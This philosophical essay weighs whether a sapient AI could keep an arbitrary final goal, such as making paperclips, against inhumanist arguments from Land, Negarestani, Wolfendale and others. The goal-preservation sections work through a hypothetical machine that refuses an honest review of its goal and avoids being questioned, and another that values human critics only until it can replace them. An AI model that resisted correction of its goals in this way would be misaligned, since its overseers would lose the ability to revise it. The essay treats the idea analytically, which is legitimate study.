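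The objection applies equally to Lê's version. Suppose a paperclip machine could press a button that would produce as many paperclips as the universe can hold, on condition that it never became any more intelligent. It would press the button, while a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would refuse. They make opposite choices, even though Lê's argument implies that they want the same thing.

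Means sometimes turn into ends, as when a miser comes to love money for itself. Land thinks modern capitalism works like this on a vast scale, and that deploring it amounts to arguing for stupidity. Negarestani calls this "contempt dressed as argument". He doesn't object to optimisation, but he thinks practical reason includes judging what is worth optimising. In any case, misers show only that means can become ends, since plenty of people earn money all their lives and still want it for what it buys.

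### Self-improvement for the sake of paperclips

Omohundro's chess robot improves itself for the sake of chess, and for the same reason it will usually avoid changing its goal. A paperclip machine could likewise improve itself for the sake of making paperclips and keep that goal.

This weakens Land's claim about competition. Triple Ampersand reports him as claiming that any intelligence that improves itself will out-compete any that does not. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that a paperclip machine that improves itself as fast as it can would lose. Land needs the stronger claim that a machine that improves itself for its own sake will out-compete one that improves itself to make more paperclips.

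Under some conditions the opposite would happen. Suppose two machines can each install three upgrades, one after another, and each upgrade uses 10 units of energy. The first upgrade saves 100 units over the machine's lifetime, the second saves 20 and the third saves 2. The paperclip machine installs two upgrades, for a net saving of 100 units. The machine that values intelligence for its own sake installs all three, for a net saving of only 92 units, which leaves it with less energy to defend itself. Competition favours machines that stop upgrading when the next upgrade would use more energy than it saves, and a machine that values intelligence for its own sake may continue past that point.

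Land's defenders can reply that the benefits of research are hard to foresee. The third upgrade might lead to an enormous breakthrough that only the machine with the will to think would discover. But a paperclip machine that knew this would have a reason to buy the third upgrade too.

A better reply is that keeping an odd goal could be a handicap. As Taylor's point about future physics suggests, a paperclip machine might have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, while a rival whose only goal was greater ability would not. Over a very long contest, even a small handicap could be decisive. But it might also be trivial for a machine that runs whole industries. Such a machine could put off making paperclips until it had defeated its rivals, and it would then face little selection pressure, though it would still have to guard against new rivals. Nobody can work out from the definition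 of intelligence how large the handicap would be or whether it would decide the contest.

### Winning is not a justification

Negarestani's other main objection is that when one intelligence out-competes another, this is a result of selection and gives no reason to think that the winner's goals are good or that anyone ought to adopt them. The objection applies even if Land is right about which intelligence would win.

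He adds that a trait can be common among survivors without having helped them survive. If every machine still running in a thousand years valued intelligence, they might all descend from one program that happened to value intelligence but outlasted the others because its owners had cheap electricity. To show that selection favoured the trait itself, Land would have to identify how it helped machines survive and say what would have happened to similar machines without the trait.

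Drawing on the Russian theorist Alexander Bogdanov, Negarestani also argues that people can often change the conditions of selection. An unregulated market might reward machines that grab resources, while a system of inspections might reward machines that people can correct. Where two systems depend on each other, selection may favour cooperation. A result about which minds win would therefore hold only under particular conditions.

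In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Lê had defended Land's preference for selection over argument with the example of bitcoin. The bitcoin network verifies payments and rejects attempts to spend the same coin twice, without a bank or a judge. Lê thinks automatic tests like this can do better than human discussion, which is open to bias and error. On this view, time and the market test minds the way the network tests payments, without anyone's agreement.

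In discussing this essay, Negarestani says that Lê replaces standards of judgement with a mechanism, declares the mechanism beyond criticism, and then treats any objection as interference. Bitcoin itself illustrates the problem, because its network settles who controls coins but not who ought to have them. If a thief steals the secret key to someone's coins and sends them to himself, the network will accept the payment as genuine.

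This objection does not affect another of Lê's arguments, which is that minds that neglect their own improvement because they believe they are free to choose their own norms will probably die out. Land could drop any suggestion that the winners deserve to win and still predict that minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake will win. For anyone worried about which machines will exist in a hundred years, that prediction matters more than whether the outcome is justified. It would not refute the orthogonality thesis, however, because a machine devoted to making paperclips could still exist, even if it later died out.

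### Selection and reasons

Land and the inhumanists both deny that a highly advanced intelligence would keep the goal of making paperclips, but their arguments need different evidence. Land's depends on how quickly the returns from self-improvement fall, how much keeping an unusual goal would handicap a machine competing with others, and whether one machine could win early enough to end the competition.

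The inhumanists' case concerns what a reasoner would do if it found it had no good reason for its goal, even if it were alone in the universe. Competition between machines could not settle that question, because a machine that was unable to give a reason for anything it did might still beat one that had given up making paperclips for excellent reasons.

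## Sapience as answerability to reasons

Premise 2 of the inhumanist argument is that sapience consists in being bound by norms of reason. Negarestani takes the idea from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who explain it by asking what it takes to make even a simple claim, such as "that's red".

### The parrot and the child

Brandom holds that a child who looks at a tomato and says "that's red" has made a claim, but that a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red has not, even if the parrot is never wrong. He holds the same of a thermostat, which responds to cold just as reliably.

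She can do things with the words that the parrot can't. She can tell you that the tomato is coloured and that it isn't green. If you ask how she knows, she can say that she is looking at it in good light. If you tell her that the lamp above it has a red bulb, she can see that this counts against her claim. Negarestani calls this the contrast between "understanding and mere reliable responsiveness to stimuli."

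At the launch of his 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani discussed a similar case with Mackay, the judgement "this is blue". Anyone who makes this judgement implies that the thing is coloured and rules out its being red, white or black. On this view, understanding a claim requires some grasp of what follows from it, what it excludes and what would support it, so nobody could have only one concept.

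Sellars used the term "space of reasons" for the practice of justifying what we say, think and do. He argued that when we say a child knows a tomato is red, we are crediting her with being able to justify what she says, as well as describing her state of mind.

But a trainer could also teach the parrot to squawk "coloured" after "red", and to fall silent when someone switched on a red lamp. With enough of these habits, it would behave much like the child. If understanding consists only of such habits, sapience is an ability that comes in degrees, and it is hard to see why having it should bind anyone to anything. Brandom answers that a claim also changes what the speaker is responsible for.

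### Keeping score

Brandom worked this out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), which Peregrin describes in *Inferentialism naturalized* as explaining linguistic meaning in terms of rule-governed social practices. Brandom's account relies mainly on two statuses, commitment and entitlement. A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to it. She may also be entitled to it, if she can justify it or heard it from someone reliable.

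Suppose Maya says "these tomatoes are red". This commits her to their being coloured, and she can't also be entitled to call them green. She has some entitlement to say that they are ripe, since red tomatoes usually are, but she isn't committed to it.

Maya's friend Ben has noticed that the stallholder uses a red bulb. He treats her as committed to her claim but not entitled to it, while she thinks she is both. Brandom calls this keeping score. Each speaker keeps track of what everyone, including themselves, is committed and entitled to, and their scores can differ. When Ben mentions the bulb, Maya can take a tomato into better light, find some other justification or withdraw the claim. If she just repeats it, Ben has reason to stop relying on her word. Negarestani observes that this game has no referee, so they have to settle the matter between themselves.

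Maya took on a commitment by choosing to speak, but she did not choose its content, which depends on a language she shares with others. Similarly, a tenant decides whether to sign a lease but can't decide afterwards that it doesn't require rent. Brandom uses this division between making a commitment and determining its content to explain how people can be bound by norms that they themselves put in place.

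This bears on the suspicion that sapience might be only an ability. A machine could in principle keep perfect score of everyone else's commitments without taking on any itself, as an anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids without giving any of them up. Brandom's speakers also keep score of their own commitments, which partly answers Newson's question of what sapience requires besides fluent speech. We could check whether a system that loses an argument withdraws the claim and stops relying on it elsewhere. But a good enough mimic would also pass this test, so passing is evidence of sapience but not proof.

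### What kind of "must" this is

When an inhumanist says that a reasoner must give up a claim she can't defend, the "must" is of the same kind as in the chess rule that a bishop must move diagonally. A player can physically push the bishop straight ahead, but the move would be illegal. Being bound by a rule is a status, like being in debt. A debtor who leaves the country still owes the money, and his creditors can rightly complain.

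Negarestani holds that the norms people acknowledge are already implicit in what they do together. He doesn't think people begin with explicit rules. If applying each rule required another rule, they could never start. People have to be able to reason correctly in practice before anyone can write down how they do it.

The theory includes a gap between what people ought to conclude and what they do conclude, because there would be no point in telling people not to contradict themselves if they were physically unable to do so. In *Whither Normativity?*, Beisecker recommends work that takes Sellars seriously because it can explain how people's behaviour departs so dramatically from the norms of rationality "to which they are properly held."

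Premise 2 therefore implies only that others could fairly criticise a sapient machine that ignored a good objection. It does not imply anything about what the machine would do, and premise 4 covers whether the machine would care.

### From commitment to revision

In *The Labor of the Inhuman* (2014), Negarestani argues that anyone who commits to being human is thereby committed to revising what "human" means.

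Negarestani begins with commitments in general. A person who makes a commitment also takes on others that they did not choose and may not have foreseen. Negarestani says that a commitment is as good as an empty utterance if nobody works out its further consequences. Working them out can reveal conflicts that have to be resolved. For example, an eighteenth-century judge might declare that every person has the right to a fair hearing, in a country whose courts refuse to hear slaves. If he admits that slaves are persons, he has to give up either his principle or his court's practice of refusing to hear them.

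Negarestani then applies this to being human. In the sense he cares about, someone is human because they can take part in giving and asking for reasons. Committing to being human means committing to finding out what this involves. Nobody can finish finding out, because the reasoning is non-monotonic, which means that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. For example, if we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

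The last step relies on the autonomy of reason, Negarestani's claim that only reason can assess or revise reason. He thinks reason grew out of language and social life, but his claim is about what justifies an inference, not what produced it. If reason is autonomous in this sense, neither biology nor tradition can put any part of our picture of ourselves beyond question. Negarestani borrows Michel Foucault's image of the portrait of man disappearing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

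Negarestani's later summary, *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), calls being human a "transferable entitlement" that an animal or a machine could acquire by becoming able to make judgements and take responsibility for them. Anyone who recognised such a machine as human would also have to recognise its freedom to do what it thought ought to be done. Negarestani adds that he now has "some critical objections" to the 2014 essay but leaves them for another occasion, so it would be unfair to treat every step of the original argument as his settled view.

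The steps about commitment in general are the strongest, but they show only that commitments are open to revision, not that anyone will have to revise them. Someone could spend a lifetime working through the consequences of "seven is a prime number" and find no reason to revise it. A conflict between commitments also doesn't determine which one must be revised. The judge could keep his court as it is by denying that slaves are persons. This freedom to choose which commitment to revise may also matter when a reasoner's final goal conflicts with something else it accepts.

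The step about being human is weaker. Many people think that having a human body, or human parents, is part of what being human means. They can accept everything Negarestani says about commitments and still reject his definition. Negarestani replies that people who define the human by a fixed nature go on to say how humans ought to live, and so depend on norms that their definition leaves out. This is a good reason to include norms in an account of what people are, but not to leave out everything else.

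The autonomy of reason has also drawn criticism. *The philosophical disability of reason*, in *Radical Philosophy*, objects that Negarestani treats philosophers' interest in the limits of reason as merely a failure, when doubt about those limits helped create philosophy. The objection has some force, because if only reason can judge reason, reasoners might never discover a blind spot they all shared. In his December 2025 essay for Triple Ampersand, Negarestani accepts that reality always exceeds any finite account of it. He thinks this is why revision never ends, and that a limit becomes a reason to revise only when someone can make it intelligible.

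### Mind as a shared achievement

*Intelligence and Spirit* places more emphasis on other people. In the conversation at its launch, Negarestani and Mackay explain that its central chapters use a toy model. Negarestani begins with a simple automaton with sensors and asks what it would need before we would recognise it as intelligent. Following Hegel, he defines mind by what it does and holds that mind always involves a community with a shared language.

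An argument that goes back to Wittgenstein helps explain why the automaton needs others. Suppose an isolated automaton has always labelled tomatoes "red", and one day it labels an orange "red" too. It might have made a mistake, or "red" might be its word for both colours. If it has only its own inclinations to go by, whatever seems right to it is right. A second automaton that can object, and must answer objections in turn, introduces a difference between seeming right and being right.

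The argument doesn't show that a reasoner always needs company. A castaway can add up his supplies, check the sum the next morning and find an error. In *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, an interview with Gironi, Negarestani says that private thoughts are modelled on a public language. This fits the castaway, who learned arithmetic before he was stranded. By the same reasoning, a machine that had learned from human speech might be able to reason alone.

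The book separates three things that people often confuse. Negarestani puts intelligent behaviours, such as solving problems and recognising patterns, at the bottom. Above them is mind, which gives structure to experience and thought, and above that is intelligence proper, which decides what to think and do with a mind. He argues that adding more learning algorithms will not by itself produce standards for judging and revising what they learn. In 2018 he contrasted minds with programs built for single tasks. Today's language models can discuss almost anything, so his case now has to depend on whether they hold themselves to any standards rather than on how narrow they are. *A Darkness unto Itself*, the 2026 essay in Triple Ampersand, no longer treats the book's account of development as the likely path for AI.

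Lê objects that the approach is dogmatic humanism, because it makes human conversation the test for every possible mind. Negarestani had raised a similar worry in his conversation with Mackay, where he asks whether people who recognise intelligence only by analogy with their own reasoning are projecting their image onto the universe. He responds by defining mind in terms of its functions and expecting artificial languages to surpass natural ones. This allows for minds very unlike ours, so long as they make something like claims and can respond to something like objections. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks a mind could do without both.

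### Revision in public

In the 2014 essay, Negarestani compared revision to a corrosive acid and spoke of a programme of reason "over which human has no hold." A reader could reasonably take this for Land's view. The 2025 essay focuses on how people can tell good revisions from bad ones. A creature that can revise its beliefs, he writes, "can manufacture better errors as easily as better truths." Revision becomes rational by meeting resistance, for example when a critic finds a counterargument or another laboratory fails to repeat a result.

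Negarestani wants institutions to record what they changed and why, so that others can tell learning from the mere amplification of what a system already does. He uses "public" to mean open to challenge, not decided by majority. A student who finds a mistake in a proof is right even if a thousand people believe the proof.

This view is more sober than that of 2014 and easier to defend. It also makes rationality depend on arrangements that may not exist. A machine that rewrote its own beliefs in secret, with nobody able to object, would not meet the standard. An inhumanist who claims that any sapient machine would correct itself must therefore assume that it would seek out criticism or criticize its own work severely.

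### Bakker's objection

R. Scott Bakker, a Canadian fantasy novelist who also writes philosophy, thinks this talk of being bound rests on an illusion. *The Rise of the Machines* (Hickman, 2014) shared Bakker's critique of Negarestani within weeks of the *Labor* essay. Bakker then attacked Wolfendale's account of rational consciousness in *Arguing No One* (2014) and wrote about Brassier in *Reason, Bondage, Discipline* (2015).

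Bakker argues in an interview by Krašovec and Bauer, *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, that a brain has almost no information about its own workings. While he talks, he is unaware of nearly everything his brain is doing, and even of most of what his tongue is doing. People still have to deal with one another, so they evolved heuristics, quick methods that rely on a few cues and ignore the rest. In his view, talk of beliefs, reasons and obligations is one of these methods. It works well for getting along with neighbours, but it carries very little information about what is really happening, and philosophers go wrong when they build theories on it. *unnecessary mechanism a reply to r scott bakker* (2013) quotes his summary that normative judgements are "ways our brain naturally mischaracterizes its own activity."

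Bakker gives the example of a man who tells a friend that there is a tiger in the bushes. If there is one, his words orient his friend's behaviour to the same tiger, and they can hunt it together. If he is lying to keep his friend away from treasure he has buried there, the same words steer his friend without giving the two of them a shared orientation. Bakker calls both cases manipulation, but he can describe the difference between them in physical terms, without saying that the liar broke a norm.

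Some evidence supports Bakker's view. In a scholarly article, he points out that what people have traditionally called memory consists of many separate systems scattered through the brain. Reason might turn out the same way. He also argues that causal knowledge is already displacing moral judgement. For example, teachers used to call some students lazy, but now make accommodations for them because they know more about the mechanisms behind the behaviour.

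The classroom example supports his argument less than it seems to. If a causal explanation were enough to invalidate a judgement, nobody could praise a student for following a proof either, since a brain process explains that too. Teachers excuse a student when the cause interferes with the student's ability to do the work, and learning of such a cause gives them a better reason for a different judgement.

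Negarestani's general reply is to distinguish what reason does from the causes that condition it. An engineer can explain why a pocket calculator displays 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, and can explain just as completely why a faulty one displays 13. Neither explanation establishes which answer is correct, and we need arithmetic for that. Negarestani allows that science might one day explain how norms arose, but he denies that the explanation would replace them.

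Bakker can answer that "correct" is another heuristic label. He takes the main argument for norms to be that causal explanation cannot replace talk of reasons, but a heuristic may be irreplaceable in daily life and still be a poor guide to what exists. An inhumanist may reply that Bakker is himself giving reasons and asking people to accept them. Whether that refutes him depends on whether anyone can opt out of the norms of agency.

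A different reply comes from McGeer, a philosopher outside the inhumanist camp. *Mind-making practices* argues that everyday talk about beliefs and intentions is primarily a way of shaping minds, whereas Bakker treats it as a crude description of them. If a woman says she will be at the station at six, others can hold her to it, and because they do, she keeps an eye on the clock. Her words help make her someone who will be there, so calling them a bad report on her brain is misleading.

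McGeer's view explains why a practice of holding people to norms would exist and work even if Bakker is right about how little access brains have to their own workings. It does not prove that anyone is really bound by those norms, because Bakker could describe the whole practice as brains training one another. He calls his theory empirical and expects neuroscience to settle it. Neuroscience could show that people are wrong about how they reason, but a complete refutation of premise 2 would have to show that no conclusion is better supported than any other, and it is harder to see what experiment could do that.

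### Where the authority comes from

Another objection is that, even if people do keep score, it is unclear why anyone should defer to the result. Suppose everyone in a village accepts that a woman who floats in water is a witch. The villagers keep score flawlessly by their own standards. If norms are whatever score-keepers treat as norms, a woman who floats seems to have no answer to the villagers.

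*Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism* (Lauer 2009) examines the two most common objections to Brandom's account of norms, that it is reductionist and that it is circular. Brandom explains norms through people's attitudes of treating one another as committed or entitled. If these attitudes are only patterns of behaviour, such as frowning at some remarks and nodding at others, he has reduced what is correct to what people happen to do. If they already include judgements about what is correct, he has assumed the norms he set out to explain.

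*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) raises a further problem with falling back on behaviour, which is that no amount of behaviour seems enough to fix which norm people are following. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who is told to keep adding two and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues 1,004, 1,008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits the teacher's rule, but it also fits the rule "add two up to 1,000, then add four".

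Lauer thinks that one reading of Brandom escapes both charges, though it requires correcting Brandom's own account of what he is doing. One natural way out is to stop trying to derive norms from something else, and to read Brandom's theory as making explicit how norms work for people who already live by some. This avoids the circle, but the theory then offers little to an agent that does not already take part in a practice governed by norms.

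Brandom's account of score-keeping partly answers the problem of the woman in the village. He gives no score-keeper final authority, not even the whole village. Anyone can ask what floating has to do with witchcraft. The villagers know that logs and ducks float too, so they already accept facts that count against their test, and they can be wrong by standards they use every day.

In the interview with Gironi, Negarestani also borrows Sellars's contrast between the building code of a builders' guild and the principles for making a house that will stand up and shelter people. A guild that controls the supply of some material can require everyone to use it, but it can't decide that a house will stand without support. On this view, the norms of reason are like the principles, and local customs of argument are like the code.

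But someone who doesn't want a house can ignore the principles of house-building. If norms of reason bind in the same way, they bind only those who have a purpose that good reasoning serves. Such norms would let us criticise a paperclip machine for making paperclips badly, but not for making them at all. For that, the inhumanists need norms that apply to every reasoner whatever it wants, and score-keeping alone does not provide them.

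## Whether a self-correcting reasoner could keep an arbitrary goal

Premise 3 of the inhumanist argument is that the norms of reason commit a reasoner to revising any final goal that reasons count against. This goes further than the uncontroversial claim that a good reasoner corrects itself, which could mean correcting only its beliefs or its means.

A man might have the final goal of owning every stamp that Iceland ever issued. If he learns that one of his stamps is a forgery, he revises a belief. If he finds that auctions are cheaper than dealers, he changes his means. If he wonders whether a complete collection deserves the next twenty years of his life, he is questioning his final goal.

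The first two revisions have clear tests, since an expert can examine the stamp and the man can compare prices. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that instrumental goals are comparatively easy to learn because an agent can keep or drop one depending on whether it helps with a further goal. A final goal can't be tested this way because it serves no further goal. Someone who never revised beliefs or means would be bad at getting stamps, so even Bostrom's thin sense of intelligence requires both kinds of revision, but it doesn't require revising a final goal.

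Some apparent changes of final goal are discoveries of what the goal already was. The collector may realise that his goal was always the company of other collectors. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Such discoveries do little to support premise 3, because they give the person no reason against the original goal.

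A final goal that is open to question may also survive the questioning, or the reasoner may put the questioning off. In a 2026 piece for Rorotoko, Wolfendale criticises economists for assuming that choosing takes no effort. He argues that attention is limited and that a life full of trivial choices leaves no room to ask how to live. A reasoner therefore has to leave most of its goals unquestioned most of the time. On these grounds, a paperclip machine could put off for a long while asking whether to make paperclips, without denying that the question is fair.

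### Wolfendale's duty to freedom

Wolfendale wants to show more than that reasoners may question their goals. He thinks there is something they all ought to care about.

In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale starts by contrasting reason with animal drives. He observes that a plant's roots find water without representing the soil, and that animals solve the particular problems evolution fitted them to solve. Language lets people go beyond these limits, which he calls "un-framing" a problem. For example, people have an evolved feel for weight that works only in the Earth's gravity, but the concept of mass, defined by its relation to force and acceleration, lets them work out how things would move elsewhere. Language also lets people describe ends that nobody yet knows how to reach, such as controlling the nuclear reactions that power the sun.

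However, the example of mass is about beliefs, not goals. Being able to describe a new goal is not a reason to give up an old one. A paperclip machine could describe many other things to make without adopting any of them as a goal.

*The Revenge of Reason* (2025) has a more ambitious argument. Newson sets out most of it, and quotes its conclusion from Wolfendale's essay "Why Does Anything Matter?". It goes roughly like this:

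1. Language lets reasoners work out what their commitments imply and remove inconsistencies between them, and language can always be extended.
2. There is therefore no ultimate belief or goal at which revision has to stop.
3. A being that can go on revising its goals in this way is free, because it sets its own goals.
4. No particular goal matters necessarily. The only thing that matters necessarily is "that something must matter".
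5. So every free being, whatever it wants, should care about its own freedom and that of others, and should promote the "unconstrained evolution" of freedom.

The move to the duty in step 5 is the hardest to accept. Perhaps an agent has to care about something in order to act. But everyone who orders in a restaurant has to order something, and it doesn't follow that they must all order the same dish or want a longer menu. If freedom is supposed to matter because nothing could matter to us without it, Negarestani's reply to Land, that needing something for every goal does not make it the real goal, applies here too. Wolfendale could answer that freedom is part of valuing anything, and so more than a means, but he would then need to show that no agent can do without it.

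The extension to other people needs a separate argument. Wolfendale holds that our ability to understand and transform ourselves depends partly on doing so collectively. Newson replies that, on Wolfendale's own account, this need not always be so. A right-wing accelerationist could treat dependence on others as another natural obstacle to overcome. A machine might likewise value human critics only until it had built better ones.

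This duty prompts Newson to object that endless revision has itself become a final goal, one that free beings are not free to give up. Newson compares this goal with the "utility" that people should maximise according to some theories, and thinks both are merely new names for "the good" in older ethical theories.

Wolfendale could avoid the objection by treating revisability as a rule of procedure. A club whose constitution lets members amend any rule does not have amending rules as its purpose, and it might go fifty years without amending one. But a rule of procedure doesn't require anyone to promote freedom, and a paperclip machine could obey it just by hearing every objection. If revisability is instead a goal to promote, it does count against killing people to make paperclips, since dead people can't revise anything. That would give the inhumanists a reason against the machine's goal,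 but their view would then have a final goal of its own.

### Goal preservation

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that a capable agent would keep its final goal. An agent that still has its present goal next year will still be working towards it, so changing the goal usually makes it less likely to be achieved. Bostrom calls this tendency to keep final goals "goal-content integrity". It doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will drop whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final goal.

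Suppose a paperclip machine expects to make 100 million tonnes of paperclips. Someone offers it an honest review of its goal, with a 10% chance of persuading it to stop at once. The machine judges the review by expected output, which would fall to (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 0) = 90 million tonnes, so it refuses and has a reason to avoid even being asked. If the review would also clear up enough confusion to raise output to 115 million tonnes if the machine keeps its goal, the expected output would be 0.9 × 115 = 103.5 million tonnes, and it would accept.

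Bostrom lists several exceptions in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might change its goals because other agents care what they are. It might delete part of a complicated goal because that part is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage it takes up. Or it might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. In every case the agent makes the change because its present goals favour it, not because the old goal was not worth having.

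Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, objects that the argument assumes a perfect reasoner. An agent with an imperfect model of the world might accidentally change its goal through an action it expected to leave the goal intact. Real systems may also use rules other than maximising expected utility, such as accepting any option that is good enough, to save time or avoid risk. Dennis is right that these agents might not keep their goals. But changing a goal by accident is not self-correction, and an agent that accepts good-enough options still needs a standard for judging what is good.

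Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the argument for goal preservation the "finality argument" and gives a second version of it. An agent would need a higher goal to justify changing its final goal, and by definition there isn't one. Totschnig notes that people do seem to change their final goals, as when someone leaves a political cause to devote herself to her family. The usual reply is that evolution left humans with a jumble of competing motives and no truly final goal. Totschnig grants that this is probably right in some cases, but not all.

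The finality argument begs the question against an inhumanist. It assumes that only a goal can justify changing a goal, but someone who asks whether a goal is worth having thinks that reasons can justify the change too. People judge beliefs by standards of evidence as well as by their other beliefs. An astronomer who drops a theory because the planets are not where it predicted is applying such a standard, which is not just another theory about planets.

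The finality argument still supports Bostrom's position, because he needs to show only that an agent could keep an arbitrary goal. A machine that scores everything by paperclips, including proposals to review its goal, would behave as the argument implies. An inhumanist can deny that this machine is sapient, but then the dispute is about whether a powerful intelligence has to be sapient.

Petersen raises a harder problem he calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine gives up paperclips for a reason, then the standard it used to reject them looks like its real final goal. If it gives them up for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. To escape the dilemma, Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning roughly how well an agent's beliefs and aims fit together and support one another. In his view, coherence can count against some goals but is too formal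 to be a goal itself.

### Asking the machine why

To see how much coherence can constrain a reasoner's goals, suppose a paperclip machine agrees to answer questions. It is sapient in the inhumanists' sense, meaning that it keeps track of its commitments and withdraws those it cannot defend. A woman asks it why it makes paperclips.

The machine might answer that people need paperclips to hold their papers together. Its questioner points out that it plans to melt down all the people, and the paper. The machine cannot keep both the answer and the plan, but it can withdraw the answer. It might say instead that paperclips are the most useful objects in the universe. She can show that this is false, and the machine will then give up the belief, but it will give up the goal only if the goal depended on that belief.

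The goal itself might be badly formed. Petersen's example is a goal that both demands and prohibits paperclips under 20 nanometres long. No agent can satisfy that goal, so the machine has to fix it, perhaps by dropping the prohibition, and will then go on making paperclips.

A bolder reply is that paperclips are good in themselves and everyone ought to make them. This is very odd but coherent. The machine would have to welcome a rival that makes more paperclips, and agree to be melted down when only its own steel is left, but it can accept both. The woman might then ask what is so good about paperclips. If the machine says that they are bent wire, she can point out that staples are too, and it must either start valuing staples or find a relevant difference. She can test each general principle it offers in the same way.

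The machine's position is easiest to defend if it says only that it wants paperclips and has no further reason. Someone asked why he wants to avoid agony will soon say much the same, though it may sound like a refusal to answer. Wolfendale holds that questioning never has to stop, but being able to ask "why?" again does not show that the last answer was wrong.

Requiring consistency does rule out one common kind of evasion. If the machine refuses to hear any serious objections, it isn't entitled to claim that it has considered them all. It can remove the inconsistency by admitting that it hasn't listened and doesn't intend to. An inhumanist could fairly say that the machine has stopped reasoning about its goal, but it hasn't contradicted itself.

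So the woman can show that the machine's arguments for its goal are bad and that its statement of the goal is muddled, but she can never show from consistency alone that the goal is wrong. Whenever two of its commitments conflict, the machine can resolve the conflict and still keep paperclips as its goal. This is partly because it has only one final goal. The stamp collector might also love his daughter and value honesty, and if he finds himself lying to her about what he spends at auctions, he has to change something. Coherence can give a mind with many final goals reason to revise them, though it doesn't settle which one to give up.

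### The coherent eccentrics

Philosophers have long argued about whether a perfectly consistent agent could have goals that everyone else finds absurd or monstrous. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seems at first to show that some goals are irrational in themselves.

Petersen discusses Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. But she is indifferent to Tuesday's pain only while it is in the future, so when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel. To prevent this, she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan. Petersen argues that she seems to change her final goals twice a week. If so, she is bad at instrumental reasoning by Bostrom's own account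 of goal preservation, and he cannot simply say that her reasoning is impeccable and her goals are strange.

That is a good point about Hortense, but it does not apply to the paperclip machine, which has the same goal every day. Hortense's trouble comes from changes in her preferences and disappears without them. Philosophy, et cetera's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) remarks that such fundamental changes complicate the case. Street also imagines a person whose mind changes every week so that on Tuesdays he still feels pain but doesn't mind it at all. Petersen accepts that this person could coherently be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, because he is always avoiding the same thing, the distress that pain normally causes.

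Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition hold that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting will thereby become ethical. Allan Gibbard replied to one of them, Christine Korsgaard, that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering. Like a paperclip maximiser, he could plan carefully, learn from his mistakes and apply his principle to everyone, including himself, without wavering from his aim.

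Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they already value, so she accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people and would not be making a mistake. Parfit thinks that some goals are irrational whatever else a person wants, so he would call Caligula mistaken even if his values were consistent.

This is the difference between formal and substantive constraints on ends. A formal constraint concerns how an agent's aims fit together, for example that its preferences should not be circular. A substantive constraint concerns what the aims are, for example that suffering is bad. Petersen quotes the philosopher Michael Smith, who concludes from Parfit's example that the line between the two is not clear. For instance, the rule "treat like cases alike" looks purely formal, but to use it against someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays,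 we have to judge that the day of the week makes no relevant difference to pain. Caligula may also follow the rule but disagree with us about which cases are alike.

Premise 3 is plausible if it requires only that reasoners make their ends fit the rest of what they accept. An agent could do that and keep a very strange goal. To rule out the goal of making paperclips, the inhumanists need either a substantive reason against it that holds for every reasoner, or a proof that reasoning itself involves some substantive commitment. Wolfendale attempts the second by arguing for a duty to freedom.

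### Goals that the agent has to work out

Petersen thinks coherence can achieve more when the goal is vague, as he thinks most goals are. "Maximise paperclips" does not specify whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to survive being used, or clips in a computer simulation. It is also unclear whether something is still a paperclip once all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, has been turned into paperclips. Programmers could answer only some of these questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out the rest of its goal itself.

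One method, which Bostrom favours for teaching machines human values, is to let the machine be unsure which goal is the right one:

Value of an outcome = the sum, over all candidate goals, of (probability that the candidate is the right goal) × (value of the outcome by that candidate)

Suppose the machine is 70% sure that only usable paperclips count, and 30% sure that anything of the right shape does. One plan would yield 100 useless clips, and another 50 usable ones. The first scores (0.7 × 0) + (0.3 × 100) = 30 and the second scores (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × 50) = 50, so the machine makes the usable ones. As it learns more about the world, the probabilities change, and so does what it tries to do. But the machine also needs a criterion for which candidate goal is "right", and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify one in detail. If that criterion never changes, it functions as a fixed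 final goal.

Petersen next argues that a coherent agent has to coordinate with its future selves. Software can be copied and merged, so a machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that inherits its goal. In a step that he does not find in Bostrom, Petersen adds that the machine is connected in the same way to its designers, because it inherited its goal from them. What they meant by "paperclip" therefore bears on what its goal is, and they wanted clips that people could use. Even if the designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge on the owner of an office supply store, her goals also came from other people and cannot be sharply separated from theirs. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

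The backward step is weak. An executor who finds an unclear clause in a will asks what the dead woman meant, because the executor's job is to carry out her wishes. A burglar might read the same will just as carefully to learn where she kept her silver. A superintelligent machine would understand its designers' intentions, but whether it treated them as guidance or only as information would depend on how it settles unclear points in its goal, and coherence doesn't favour either approach. The last step has the same difficulty, since a general may know exactly what the enemy wants and feel no pressure to reconcile it with his own aims.

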